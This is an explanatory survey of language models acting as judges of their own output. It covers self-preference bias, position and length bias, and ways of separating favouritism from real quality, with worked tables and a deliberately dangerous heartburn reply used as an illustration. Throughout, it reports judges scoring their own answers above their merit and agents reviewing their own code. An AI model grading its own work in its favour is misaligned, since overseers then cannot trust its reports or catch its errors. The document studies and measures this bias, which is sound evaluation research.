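# Language models as judges of their own output: checklists, pairwise comparison and classification

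## What does it mean for a language model to judge its own output?

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce text of their own. A language model acts as a judge when it reads an output, usually together with the question that prompted it, and returns a verdict. The model that wrote the output is the author model. The same model often fills both roles, which is called self-judging whether or not the judge is told who wrote the text. The main worry about self-judging is self-preference bias, a judge's tendency to grade its own output more favourably than the quality warrants, beyond any leniency it shows to all texts.

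Models grade text mainly because human evaluation is "exceptionally slow and costly", as Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an early systematic study of model grading. Chat assistants also get open-ended requests, such as one for a travel blog post about Hawaii, that a program can't grade by matching the response to an answer key. A strong model can at least read the response. In the study's tests, GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, agreed with human voters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another.

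The volume of judgments has grown a good deal since. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) checked 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results against 41,180 medical criteria, sending each criterion to GPT-4.1 in a separate request. A physician who spent one minute on each criterion would need almost 690 hours.

### Three forms of grading

Suppose a user writes that their chest has felt tight for an hour and asks whether it is heartburn. A model replies, "This is most likely heartburn. Take an antacid and sit upright. Call an ambulance if the pain spreads to your arm or jaw." The reply is fluent and calm but dangerous, because an hour of chest tightness can be a sign of a heart attack and calls for emergency help at once.

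One way to grade the reply is with a checklist, a list of yes/no criteria that the judge applies to a single output. Many papers call it a rubric. A checklist for this question might hold three items:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells the user to call emergency services now | +10 |
| Names warning signs of a heart attack, such as pain in the arm or jaw | +4 |
| Puts the symptom down to heartburn without an examination | −8 |

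HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for medical chat, works in much this way. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each criterion has a positive or negative point value. The judge receives the conversation and one criterion at a time, and must return a short explanation and a "true" or "false", according to the grading prompt reprinted in *HealthBench-Psych* (2026). If a criterion has several parts, the answer must meet all of them, but if it only lists examples, one is enough. For a criterion with negative points, "true" means the answer has the fault, so a good answer should be marked "false". *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) reports that the judge is not given the point values.

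The answers to yes/no questions can still depend on how strict the judge is. A strict judge would answer no, yes and yes for the heartburn reply, for a total of −4. A lenient judge might accept the conditional advice about an ambulance and answer yes to the first question, then treat "most likely" as enough of a hedge to answer no to the third, for a total of 14.

In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two outputs and picks the better one or declares a tie. The second might be, "Tightness that lasts an hour can be a heart attack even when it feels like heartburn. Call an ambulance now." Much of the method's appeal is that nobody has to write criteria in advance. But the verdict is only relative, so the better of two bad answers still wins. The number of pairs also grows with the square of the number of models, and eight models make 28 pairs for every question. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues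 (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, avoided judging each pair separately by having each judge rank eight answers to a clinical question, including its own, in a single pass. Each ranking implies seven comparisons between the judge's own answer and the others.

Classification assigns one output to a category, such as safe or unsafe, correct or incorrect, or approve or reject. A developer could have a judge classify the heartburn reply and show it to the user only if the label is "safe". Classification often determines whether an output is used, so a single label that is too lenient can have immediate consequences. In some studies, the judge instead gives a number, such as a risk score from 0 to 10, which becomes a classification once someone sets a threshold.

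### Gold labels, position bias and length bias

To find out whether a judge is right, researchers compare its verdict with a reference verdict, called a gold label. Sometimes a program can produce this label, as when a few lines of code check whether a response followed an instruction to write without commas. Pombal and colleagues chose two benchmarks because a program can check the responses. For medical advice, the label has to come from people or, failing that, from a panel of other models.

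Labels from people have limits too. HealthBench includes 29,511 judgements, each with verdicts from two to five physicians. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports how well Google's model Gemma-4-31B matched those physicians, using a score that averages performance over the "met" and "not met" verdicts and equals 1 for a perfect match. The model scored 0.698, while the physicians scored 0.672 against one another. This is encouraging for automated grading, but it also means that the physicians' labels are uncertain for some criteria. Where physicians disagree, it is hard to say what an unbiased verdict would have been.

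Judges also make errors unrelated to authorship. One is position bias, the tendency to favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write two similar answers to each question and showed them to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, in under 24%. The usual remedy is to ask twice with the order swapped and count a win only when the verdicts agree.

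Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a tendency to favour longer answers even when they are no better. The same team took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each with a reworded copy of that list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, while GPT-4 preferred it 9% of the time.

Those models are long obsolete, but both biases persist in newer ones. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found them in judges that read images as well as text, with length the greater weakness, and *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that the strength of length bias varies between developers' models. *InclusionMed* (2026) notes that HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases drawn from clinicians' own queries, now adjusts its scores for answer length. Length bias matters particularly in self-judging because a model that both writes and rewards long answers will appear to favor its own work, even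 if it would reward long answers from other sources just as much.

### Four things "the same model" can mean

Papers and product pages often state that a model graded itself without saying how, and the phrase covers at least four situations.

Someone can paste the heartburn reply into a new conversation with the model that wrote it and ask for a grade. The judge has the same weights (the numbers, fixed by training, that determine how the model behaves), but the reply is presented to it as supplied material. In this setup, called a fresh context, any favouritism has to come from something in the text itself, such as its style or opinions. Ansari and colleagues ran their main test this way, hiding the author models' names and randomising the order of the answers.

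The user may instead continue the same conversation and ask how risky that advice was, so that the reply appears as the judge's own earlier turn. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) kept the output fixed, changed only this framing, and found that models often gave a more favourable verdict when the output appeared as their own turn. The effect was strongest when the judge had actually just written the output. Self-attribution bias is distinct from self-preference bias because it concerns a change of verdict on the same output.

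A third possibility is to use a fresh context and name the author, with a line such as "you wrote this". The findings conflict. Khullar and colleagues saw very little effect from an explicit statement of authorship, but Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, saw a clear one. Their ten judges scored sets of story ingredients on a seven-point scale. A set averaged about 4.9 under the label "your own selection" and about 4.5 under "another language model", no matter which model had made it. Ansari and colleagues put real model names on all eight medical answers and found that self-preference became slightly weaker. The tasks differ a lot. Story ingredients can't be checked with tests as a code patch can, so a judge may rely more on the label. That is a guess, since no one has run the three designs on the same material.

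Finally, the judge can be a sibling of the author model, meaning another model from the same family, as when Gemma 3 27B grades Gemma 3 12B. This is not strictly self-judging, but siblings tend to resemble each other. Pombal and colleagues therefore measure favouritism towards siblings separately and exclude siblings when measuring how a judge treats unrelated models.

### Where models grade themselves

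Language models judge their own output most often in software development. On GitHub, a code-sharing site, a proposed change is called a pull request, and someone normally reviews it before it is added to the code. According to GitHub (2026), its coding agent Copilot now runs Copilot code review on its own changes before opening a pull request. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, found 248,641 agent-written pull requests that an AI tool had reviewed. The same product had written and reviewed 208,145 of them, but the share varied widely by product. Copilot reviewed 95.7% of the AI-reviewed requests it wrote, while other products reviewed nearly all of those written by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

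Selvanayagam and Ghaleb warn that the same product can run different models. Copilot's users can choose which model writes the code, so in a "Copilot on Copilot" review, the code may be written and reviewed by the same model, two related models or two unrelated ones.

People may look at the code as well, but they often leave no record of it. In the repositories studied in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 58% of the agent-written pull requests with a recorded review had comments only from agents. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reports that code output per engineer at the company grew 200% in a year, and that human review became a bottleneck, which led Anthropic to run agent reviewers on nearly every pull request. In its guide to Claude Code, Anthropic recommends reviewing in a fresh context, saying that Claude then "won't be biased toward code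 it just wrote". A fresh context removes the shared conversation, but the reviewer still has the same weights as the model that wrote the code.

A model can also judge its own output in a benchmark. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks models, describes a test of long office projects. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is one of the models tested, its medium setting anchors the scale at 1000, and it is one of three models that mark the checklists. The company uses three judges to reduce bias towards submissions from the same model or family. However, only one judge marks each criterion, and it is always the same one. With the criteria spread evenly, GPT-5.5 is still the only judge for roughly a third of its own marks.

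In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) made GPT-5.6 Luna the grader for three benchmarks in its index, after its verdicts were checked against human ones. Luna is also scored on that index, and the programmer Willison (2026) noted its score of 52 the same month. A grader has far less room to favour its own output when it only checks whether an answer matches a known one than when it judges essays.

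Developers also use models' feedback to improve those same models, as *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes. If the judge is biased, this could reinforce its biases in the model and make the model worse at the task.

### Biased, or right?

A count of how often judges pick their own work does not distinguish mistakes from correct choices. Suppose a judge compares the two replies about chest tightness and picks its own. This is a serious mistake in its own favour if it wrote the heartburn reply, but the correct choice if it wrote the reply that sends the user to hospital.

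A model may prefer its own answers without being biased. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues did not conclude that GPT-4 was biased, although it gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than human voters did. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises the same objection to later work that asked a model whether its text was better than another model's. Khullar and colleagues list two explanations other than bias. A stronger model is better at recognizing good answers, including its own. Developers also build different values into their models, so each model may rate the answer it would have written as better by its own values.

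The story experiment shows that the raw gap between a judge's scores for its own selections and for others' can be misleading. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 had the widest gap of the ten judges, scoring its own selections 1.09 points above everyone else's, but nearly every other judge also placed Kimi's selections among the best. Grok 4.3 scored its own work 0.67 points below the rest.

A model can wrongly approve its own answer without favouring it for being its own. For example, a model that treats an hour of chest tightness as probable heartburn will give that advice and later approve it, but it would also approve the same advice from any other model. The wrong verdict still benefits the judge, so distinguishing it from favouritism requires a gold label for the answer and a record of how the same judge treats the same mistake in other models' work.

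## How can favouritism be told apart from a better answer?

The simplest measure of self-preference bias is the gap between the score a judge gives its own output and the scores it gives other models' outputs. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, defined the bias more strictly, as a model rating its own text above other texts that human annotators find equally good. In practice, though, they measured the simpler gap, as Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) point out in *Play Favorites*. Part of that gap can reflect a real difference in quality, as with Kimi K2.6 in the story experiment.

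### Along the row or down the column

Suppose models A, B and C each answer a question, and each then scores all three answers out of ten.

| | Answer by A | Answer by B | Answer by C | Own score minus average of the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 6 | 5 | +2.5 |
| Judge B | 7 | 7 | 5 | +1 |
| Judge C | 7 | 6 | 6 | −0.5 |
| Own judge minus average of outside judges | +1 | +1 | +1 | |

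Each judge gives its own answer exactly one point more than the other two judges do, as a comparison down the columns shows. A gives its own answer 8 where the others give it 7, B gives its own 7 where they give it 6, and C gives its own 6 where they give it 5. Comparing scores along the rows instead makes A look badly biased, B slightly biased and C too modest. The rows differ only because A wrote the best answer and C the worst.

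Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found the same problem in real data. They had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers in 9,312 judgments. No judge graded its own output, so the study concerns favouritism towards a family, but the arithmetic carries over. They write the average support that judge j gives author c as a sum:

P(j, c) = μ + a_j + b_c + γ_jc

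Here μ is the overall average, a_j is the judge's general generosity, b_c is the author's strength, and γ_jc is any extra support this judge gives this author. In pairwise comparison a_j disappears, because supporting one answer means withholding support from the other. The b terms add up to zero across the four families, and the γ terms add up to zero along every row and column. A judge's support for its own family, minus its average support for the other three, is therefore 4/3 × (b + γ), which mixes the family's strength with the judge's favouritism. The judge's support for its own family, minus the other three judges' average support for that same family, is 4/3 × γ, which measures only the favouritism.

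Qwen judges seemed to favour their own family by 16.0 percentage points on the row measure, and Yi judges by −0.4. These scores closely followed the strength of each family's answers, with a correlation of 0.95. Both families scored 7.6 points on the column measure, so the row measure had missed Yi's preference because Yi's answers were weaker.

Comparing a judge's scores for its own answers with other judges' scores for them doesn't always show favouritism. *UDA* (2025) made this comparison on Arena Hard, a benchmark for chat models, and found that some judges overrated their own answers while others underrated them, with a range from −38% to +90%.

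When judges give scores instead of pairwise verdicts, differences in leniency can distort the column comparison. In the small table every judge gives 19 points in total, so none is more lenient than another. If judge B added two points to every score, its row would read 9, 9, 7, and the column comparison would give B a bias of +3 and the other two a bias of 0, although no judge's favouritism had changed. Subtracting each judge's average score first corrects this. Asking for ranks does too, since a judge can't put every answer first. Answer Rank Bias, the main measure that Ansari and colleagues use for medical answers, is a column comparison of ranks.

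Even then, the outside judges set the standard, and they may be wrong. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 70B answer the same requests and then judge both sets of answers. Qwen preferred its own answers in 52.3% of cases, while Llama preferred Qwen's in 50.0%. A column comparison would attribute the 2.3-point difference to Qwen's favouritism. But a panel of three models from other families preferred Qwen's answers in 54.5% of cases. If the panel is right, Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, and Llama was the biased judge, preferring its own answers 4.5 percentage points more often than it should have.

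### Checking the judge against a gold label

Chen, Wang and colleagues quantify this comparison with the DBG score, short for the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge. The score is the win rate a judge gives its own answers minus their win rate under the gold labels. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* had taken a similar approach in 2024, using human preferences as the reference. It tested eight models and found a significant bias in GPT-4.

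The DBG score separates δ, the real difference in quality between the judge's answer and its opponent's, from b, the bonus that the judge adds to its own answer. A fair judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A biased judge picks it with probability σ(δ + b). The score is the average difference between these two probabilities, so a win that the answer earned on quality doesn't count as bias.

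The same bonus can produce different DBG scores, depending on how much the two answers differ in quality. A bonus of 0.5 raises the judge's chance of picking its own answer from 50% to 62% when the two answers are equally good, but only from 95% to 97% when its own answer is far better (δ = 3). DBG scores from even and lopsided match-ups are therefore hard to compare.

The smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters (weights), had a DBG score of 41.7 points against Llama 3.1 70B, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased and make better judges.

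Their gold labels deserve some caution. On 100 answer pairs, the panel and human annotators gave one model similar win rates, 66% and 63%, but they agreed on only 74% of individual pairs. A DBG score of two or three points is no larger than the gap between those win rates.

Tasks with checkable answers avoid much of this doubt. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) had eleven judges compare their own answers with those of seven other models on maths problems, factual multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. They looked closely at cases where exactly one of the two answers was correct, because the right verdict is then beyond dispute.

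Most of the self-preference in strong models was legitimate. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own maths answer in 55% of all comparisons, with ties counting as no preference. When it chose its own answer and only one of the two was correct, its own was the correct one 97% of the time. Models that solved more problems were better judges, and the correlation between solving and judging ranged from 0.71 on factual questions to 0.90 on code.

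The same model did much worse when its own maths answer was wrong and the other was right, still choosing its own 86% of the time. The two percentages are compatible because they have different denominators. Suppose a judge makes 100 comparisons, each with exactly one correct answer, and its own answer is the correct one in 97. If it votes for itself in 90 of those 97 and in all three of the others, then 90 of its 93 votes for itself are correct, or about 97%, even though it missed all three of its own errors.

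The 86% figure is less reliable than it looks because it is an unweighted average over seven opponents, and the figure was 100% against five of them. A weak opponent seldom solves a problem that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so some of those 100% figures are probably based on a handful of problems. Against GPT-4o, a much stronger opponent, the figure was 53%.

### Two errors that can cancel out

The two Chen teams seem to disagree about size. One found that bias shrinks as models grow, and the other found that stronger models cling more to their mistakes. A formula from Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, shows how both can be true:

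Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

Acc is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer is better, according to the gold label. ILSP, for illegitimate self-preference, is the average probability that the judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse. LSP, for legitimate self-preference, is the same probability when its answer is better. The first product measures how often the judge wrongly votes for its own answer, and the second measures how often it wrongly votes against it.

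Suppose a judge wrote the better answer in 60 of 100 comparisons. It votes for itself in 54 of those 60, so its LSP is 0.9, and in 20 of the other 40, so its ILSP is 0.5. The unearned credit is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 and the unrecognised merit is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the bias is 0.20 − 0.06 = 0.14. Counting votes gives the same result, since the judge voted for itself 74 times but wrote the better answer only 60 times.

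A judge that tosses a coin would pick its own answer in 50 of 100 comparisons on average. If its answer was better in only 20 of them, its measured bias would be 30 points, even though it doesn't favour its own answers. If its answer was better in 80, the bias would be −30.

Something like this seems to have happened with the smallest Qwen model. When Roytburg and colleagues reran the comparison with Llama 3.1 70B, the Qwen model gave its own worse answers a 49.8% chance of being better. That is close to random guessing, which is enough to produce a very large DBG score against a far stronger opponent. The 14-billion-parameter version gave its own worse answers a 24.9% chance. That is still much too high, but its DBG score was close to zero because it also failed to recognise some of its better answers. So the DBG score is a fair guide to how far a judge's win rates are off, but it doesn't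 reliably show why.

### Human ratings and lenient judges

Spiliopoulou and colleagues approach the problem with a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each of several factors contributes to a score. Leaving out some terms, their model is:

judge's score = judge's general level + β × human score + γ (for the judge's own output only)

The general level accounts for the judge's leniency, β measures how closely the judge follows human ratings, and γ is the self-preference bias. The full version adds terms for favouritism towards a model family and for the quality being assessed. In the paper's illustration, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If humans rate two answers at 0.5 each, the judge gives 0.65 to the one it wrote and 0.40 to the other.

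For the real data, nine models answered 596 requests. Three trained raters and the same nine models then scored every answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness and faithfulness to the source. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than the human ratings would predict. Claude 2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own answers lower than predicted. The strongest effects were small, around 0.02, but average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.00. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about 0.02 apart, so a bias of that size could reverse their order.

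Spiliopoulou and colleagues acknowledge that noisy human ratings could inflate these estimates. If the raters miss part of what makes a strong model's answers better but the judge notices it, the judge will score those answers higher than the human ratings predict, and the regression will count the excess as self-preference. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but their agreement after correcting for chance was weak, at 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

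The results fit this worry rather well, since two strong models showed a positive bias and a weak one showed a negative bias. But some checks count against it. The bias of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained when other models' ratings replaced the human ones, and when the team removed the weakest models from the data. Controlling for length changed almost nothing. Llama 3 8B's negative bias came largely from one quality, faithfulness, on which humans saw little difference between the models. On balance, the bias of the two stronger models looks real, but its exact size depends on how much quality the raters missed.

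The regression also pools all the questions, so it may compare a judge's own answers with equally rated answers to easier questions. This matters because a judge's mistakes fall on questions it could not answer, where it may be a poor judge of anyone's answers.

### The same judge and somebody else's mistake

Roytburg and colleagues control for this by giving the judge another model's mistake on the same question. Suppose the judge wrote the heartburn reply and prefers it to the one that calls for an ambulance. The researchers look for a third model that also gave a bad reply, and ask the judge to compare that reply with the ambulance one. If the judge gives its own bad reply a 70% chance of being better and the third model's bad reply 60%, then poor judgement accounts for 60 percentage points and authorship for at most 10.

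The researchers define self-preference bias as this excess. A stand-in qualifies if the gold label ranks it the same way against the opponent's answer as it ranks the judge's own. If several models qualify, the researchers average over them. They show each pair in both orders to offset position bias and test whether the average excess is above zero.

The team applied this control to four earlier lines of work, including work by both Chen teams and by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng. Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. Half the experiments lost statistical significance, and by the team's count 44% showed no bias or a negative one. The table below shows some of the results. The last column is the excess over the control, and the column before it is the first figure minus that excess.

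| Judge and task | Probability of choosing its own worse answer | Probability of choosing the stand-in | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, factual questions | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, factual questions | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, open-ended requests | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, open-ended requests | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
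| Llama 3.1 8B, maths | 32.9% | 37.6% | −4.7 |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |
| GPT-3.5, news summaries | 46.8% | 69.0% | −22.2 |

The control reverses the ranking by size that the DBG score suggested. On open-ended requests, the smallest Qwen model goes from most biased to unbiased, while the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions still show an excess of 9.2 and 11.9 points. Several larger models also show a clear excess on factual questions. The effect therefore remains in the models that people would be more likely to choose as judges.

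The 89.6% figure quoted from *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* is defined in three different ways. In the body of the paper, it is the average share of measured self-preference that disappears under the control. In the abstract, it is attached to the experiments that remain significant. In the lay summary on the conference page, it is the share of reported cases with no sign of true self-preference. Only the body's version fits the paper's table of results, where the reductions average about 90% without the four rows on news summaries and 93.5% with them.

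The average reduction of 90% includes cases where the excess is negative. These count as reductions of more than 100% and pull the average up, so a typical judge may keep more than a tenth of its bias. Qwen2.5-72B keeps more than a third of its measured self-preference on maths, and Qwen2.5-32B keeps about half on open-ended requests. From the literature as a whole, Chae and colleagues suggest that most reported self-preference may come from flaws in measurement, with the cause of any remainder still in dispute. That seems right for the published totals, but it can't be assumed of every judge.

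One proposed remedy is to have judges reason step by step before giving a verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they did this, but Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results when they repeated the test with their control. With reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B's excess on factual questions fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points, but Qwen2.5-14B's excess on maths rose from −2.8 to 18.4.

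### Is an equally wrong answer a fair stand-in?

The method depends on the stand-in's answer being as bad as the judge's own, but the gold labels establish only that both are worse than the opponent's. One may be slightly worse and the other far worse. Roytburg and colleagues checked whether judges and their stand-ins were at least similar in overall ability, and found a correlation of 0.85 between their win rates. They also repeated the analysis without stand-ins from the judge's own family, since a judge might favour those too, and the results barely changed.

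The match is least convincing for news summaries, which produced the largest reversals. The stand-ins for GPT-4 came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer than GPT-4. Their summaries may have been better than GPT-4's, even where the gold judge, GPT-5, placed both below the opponent's. GPT-4 would then be right to favour them more. The stand-ins for GPT-3.5 were also newer models, though much smaller. The negative figures are good evidence against strong favouritism in these two judges, but they don't establish that either model is biased against itself.

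Another problem is that, on tasks with a single correct answer, the control can count a repeated mistake as favouritism. Suppose the correct answer to a maths problem is 15, the judge's own answer is 12, and the stand-in's is 20. The judge may well work the problem out again, get 12 again and vote for 12, but it has no such reason to vote for 20. The control would record an excess, although the judge would have voted for 12 no matter who wrote it.

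To deal with this, the researchers repeated the analysis using only stand-ins that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, so that the two differed only in their reasoning and wording. In a second check, they kept only the two stand-in models closest to the judge in overall accuracy. They describe the results as consistent, with the sign changing for two judges, but their table shows it changing for four of the eleven judges in at least one of the checks.

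The same-answer check is the more informative of the two. Averaged over maths, factual questions and code, the excess disappeared for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B, but was 13.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5-32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5-72B. Since the stand-in gave the same wrong answer, the judge's tendency to accept that answer can't explain the difference. This is the best evidence in the study that some large models favour their own text. It is not conclusive, because with the stand-ins closest in accuracy, only Qwen2.5-72B's excess remained about two standard errors above zero (a standard error is the typical size of a chance deviation). However, that check used far fewer stand-ins, so a real effect would have been harder to detect.

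The control can also subtract too much. Awuni and colleagues cite earlier research in which judges favoured models that behave like them. If a judge favours its own output because of its style, it will also favour a stand-in with a similar style. The subtraction then removes part of the preference it is supposed to measure, so the excess is a lower bound on the bias. Leaving out stand-ins from the same family only partly corrects this, because models from different developers can also resemble each other.

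If the judge and the stand-in both wrongly blame heartburn, and the judge votes for either answer over the correct one, the excess is zero, as it should be for an error that isn't favouritism. Roytburg and colleagues attribute what they subtract to the judge's uncertainty, but some judges are confident in the wrong answer. An unsure judge would vote for the worse answer about half the time. On factual questions where Llama 3.2 1B was right and Qwen2.5-32B was wrong, Qwen2.5-32B gave its own answer an average probability of 99.9%, and the stand-ins' answers about 91%. It was almost as confident in other models' errors as in its own.

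The raw figure therefore still matters to anyone who wants a model to catch its own mistakes. Qwen2.5-72B gives its wrong maths answers a 54% chance of being better than a correct one, and it misses those errors whether it favours the answers because it wrote them or because it holds a mistaken belief. The remedy depends on the cause. Hiding the author's style might reduce favouritism, but it can't correct a false belief about heartburn, and an outside judge can do so only if it doesn't share that belief.

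## What happens when a model marks its own output against a checklist?

A checklist should leave a judge little room for favouritism, because whoever wrote it has already decided what a good answer needs and the judge only has to say whether the answer contains each item. How much room is left depends on who wrote the items, how they worded them and how the verdicts are converted into a score.

### Who writes the items

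Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria and tailored them to individual conversations, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). The benchmark has 5,000 conversations and, by Pombal and colleagues' count, 48,562 distinct criteria. In the portion that *Does the Citation Matter?* applied to Google's summaries, the median case had 12 criteria and the longest had 48. About 30% of these criteria described content that an answer should avoid.

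Few developers can afford that much expert time. *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) splits the work between people and a model. People chose the qualities to grade, such as fluency, divided each into narrower ones, such as grammar and formatting, and wrote a yes/no question for each. GPT-4o then added variants, such as a question about the spelling of names based on "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" Finally, GPT-4o removed questions that overlapped, strayed from the quality being graded, or could be answered "yes" without the text being better. The team left the choice of qualities to people because models had confused them, for instance by mixing up coherence and fluency.

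TICK, the method Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues describe in *TICKing All the Boxes*, has a language model do everything, including writing a new checklist for each instruction. In *IF-CRITIC*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to write the checklists.

*AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) presents a software library that collects ten published methods for writing checklists and sorts them into five strategies. In two of these, a model writes a separate checklist for each request, either directly from the request or by contrasting good responses with bad ones. The other three produce one checklist for a whole dataset, starting from reviewers' comments, from qualities that experts have defined, or from sessions in which people and models think aloud while grading.

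### From verdicts to a score

A judge can mark checklist items one at a time, as in HealthBench, or all together. Lee and colleagues put related questions into a single request because a pilot had shown no noticeable difference and combining them cost less. Marking 1,600 summaries cost them about $66 with GPT-4 Turbo and $1.30 with GPT-4o-mini.

The verdicts are then combined into a score. HealthBench divides the points an answer earns by the most it could have earned. For the heartburn reply that maximum is 14, since a perfect answer earns the points for the first two items and avoids the third. Lee and colleagues take the share of questions answered "yes", so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75. Zhou and Tan's library also offers a weighted share, the total weight of the passed items divided by the total weight of all items. These last two rules only work if every "yes" counts in the answer's favor,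 so the third item has to be reworded as "Avoids putting the symptom down to heartburn without an examination".

| Scoring rule | Strict judge | Lenient judge |
|---|---|---|
| Points earned out of 14 (HealthBench) | −4/14 = −29% | 14/14 = 100% |
| Weighted share, with weights 10, 4 and 8 | 4/22 = 18% | 22/22 = 100% |
| Plain share of passed items (*CheckEval*) | 1/3 = 33% | 3/3 = 100% |

The strict judge gives the same three verdicts in every row, but the score ranges from −29% to 33%. If it gave a lenient verdict on the ambulance item alone, the score would rise by 71 percentage points under HealthBench's rule and by 33 under the plain share. Favouritism on one heavily weighted item can therefore affect the score more than favouritism on several lightly weighted ones.

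### Do checklists make judges more reliable?

Cook and colleagues report that a judge agreed exactly with human preferences 52.2% of the time when it used a TICK checklist, and 46.4% when it scored the output directly. Zhou and Tan ran TICK on 100 pairs of responses in which one response was already known to be preferred. The preferred response scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10, and the same in 15.

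Lee and colleagues tested twelve judges on summaries and chat replies that people had already rated. They compared their checklist with G-Eval, in which the judge gives each quality a single rating, for example on a scale of 1 to 5. On summaries, the judges' correlation with human ratings averaged 0.48 with the checklist and 0.40 with G-Eval. Most of the gains came from judges that had done badly with G-Eval. GPT-4o rose from 0.32 to 0.50, while Mistral-Large rose only from 0.52 to 0.55. On chat replies, two judges did worse with the checklist.

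Their main claim is that agreement among the judges rose by 0.45 on average. That figure matches the gain in Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, averaged over six overlapping groups of judges and both datasets. Fleiss's kappa, the other measure they report, also rose, but by about 0.23 on the same average, so the size of the improvement depends a good deal on the statistic.

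When HealthBench's standard judge, GPT-4.1, was compared with physicians, it scored 0.709 on the measure that weighs "met" and "not met" verdicts equally. *Does the Citation Matter?* got 0.707 when it repeated the test on a sample of 3,000 responses. There may be little room for improvement, because physicians disagree with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases, mainly over borderline answers. About 82% of the variation in their verdicts was specific to the individual case and not explained by the criterion or the physician. In a Japanese version of the benchmark, *JHealthBench-L* (2026), two physicians agreed on 75.6% of items, and their scores for a whole case differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks.

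GPT-4.1 and Gemma-4-31B each agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other, but the two judges aren't interchangeable. Gemma-4-31B was more lenient on the criteria written for particular conversations. *MeditronFO* therefore compares models only when the same judge scored them, and doesn't compare its scores with published ones.

Some results are less favourable to checklists. In *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025) tested six ways of generating checklists with eight judges. They used a checklist only where a judge's repeated verdicts had been inconsistent. In pairwise comparison, this made a significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of method and judge. When judges rated single responses from 1 to 5, it made no significant difference in any of them. The team also removed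 items one at a time and found that, in checklists that had made a judge agree less with human ratings, about 40% of the items did some harm, mostly slight.

Two features of this study weaken the conclusion. The human raters agreed only weakly on the 1-to-5 scale, with correlations of 0.35 and 0.52, which makes it hard for any method to match them more closely. Furuhashi and colleagues' judges also gave an overall verdict after answering the checklist items, and that verdict did not have to follow from their answers. HealthBench and *CheckEval* calculate the score directly from the answers.

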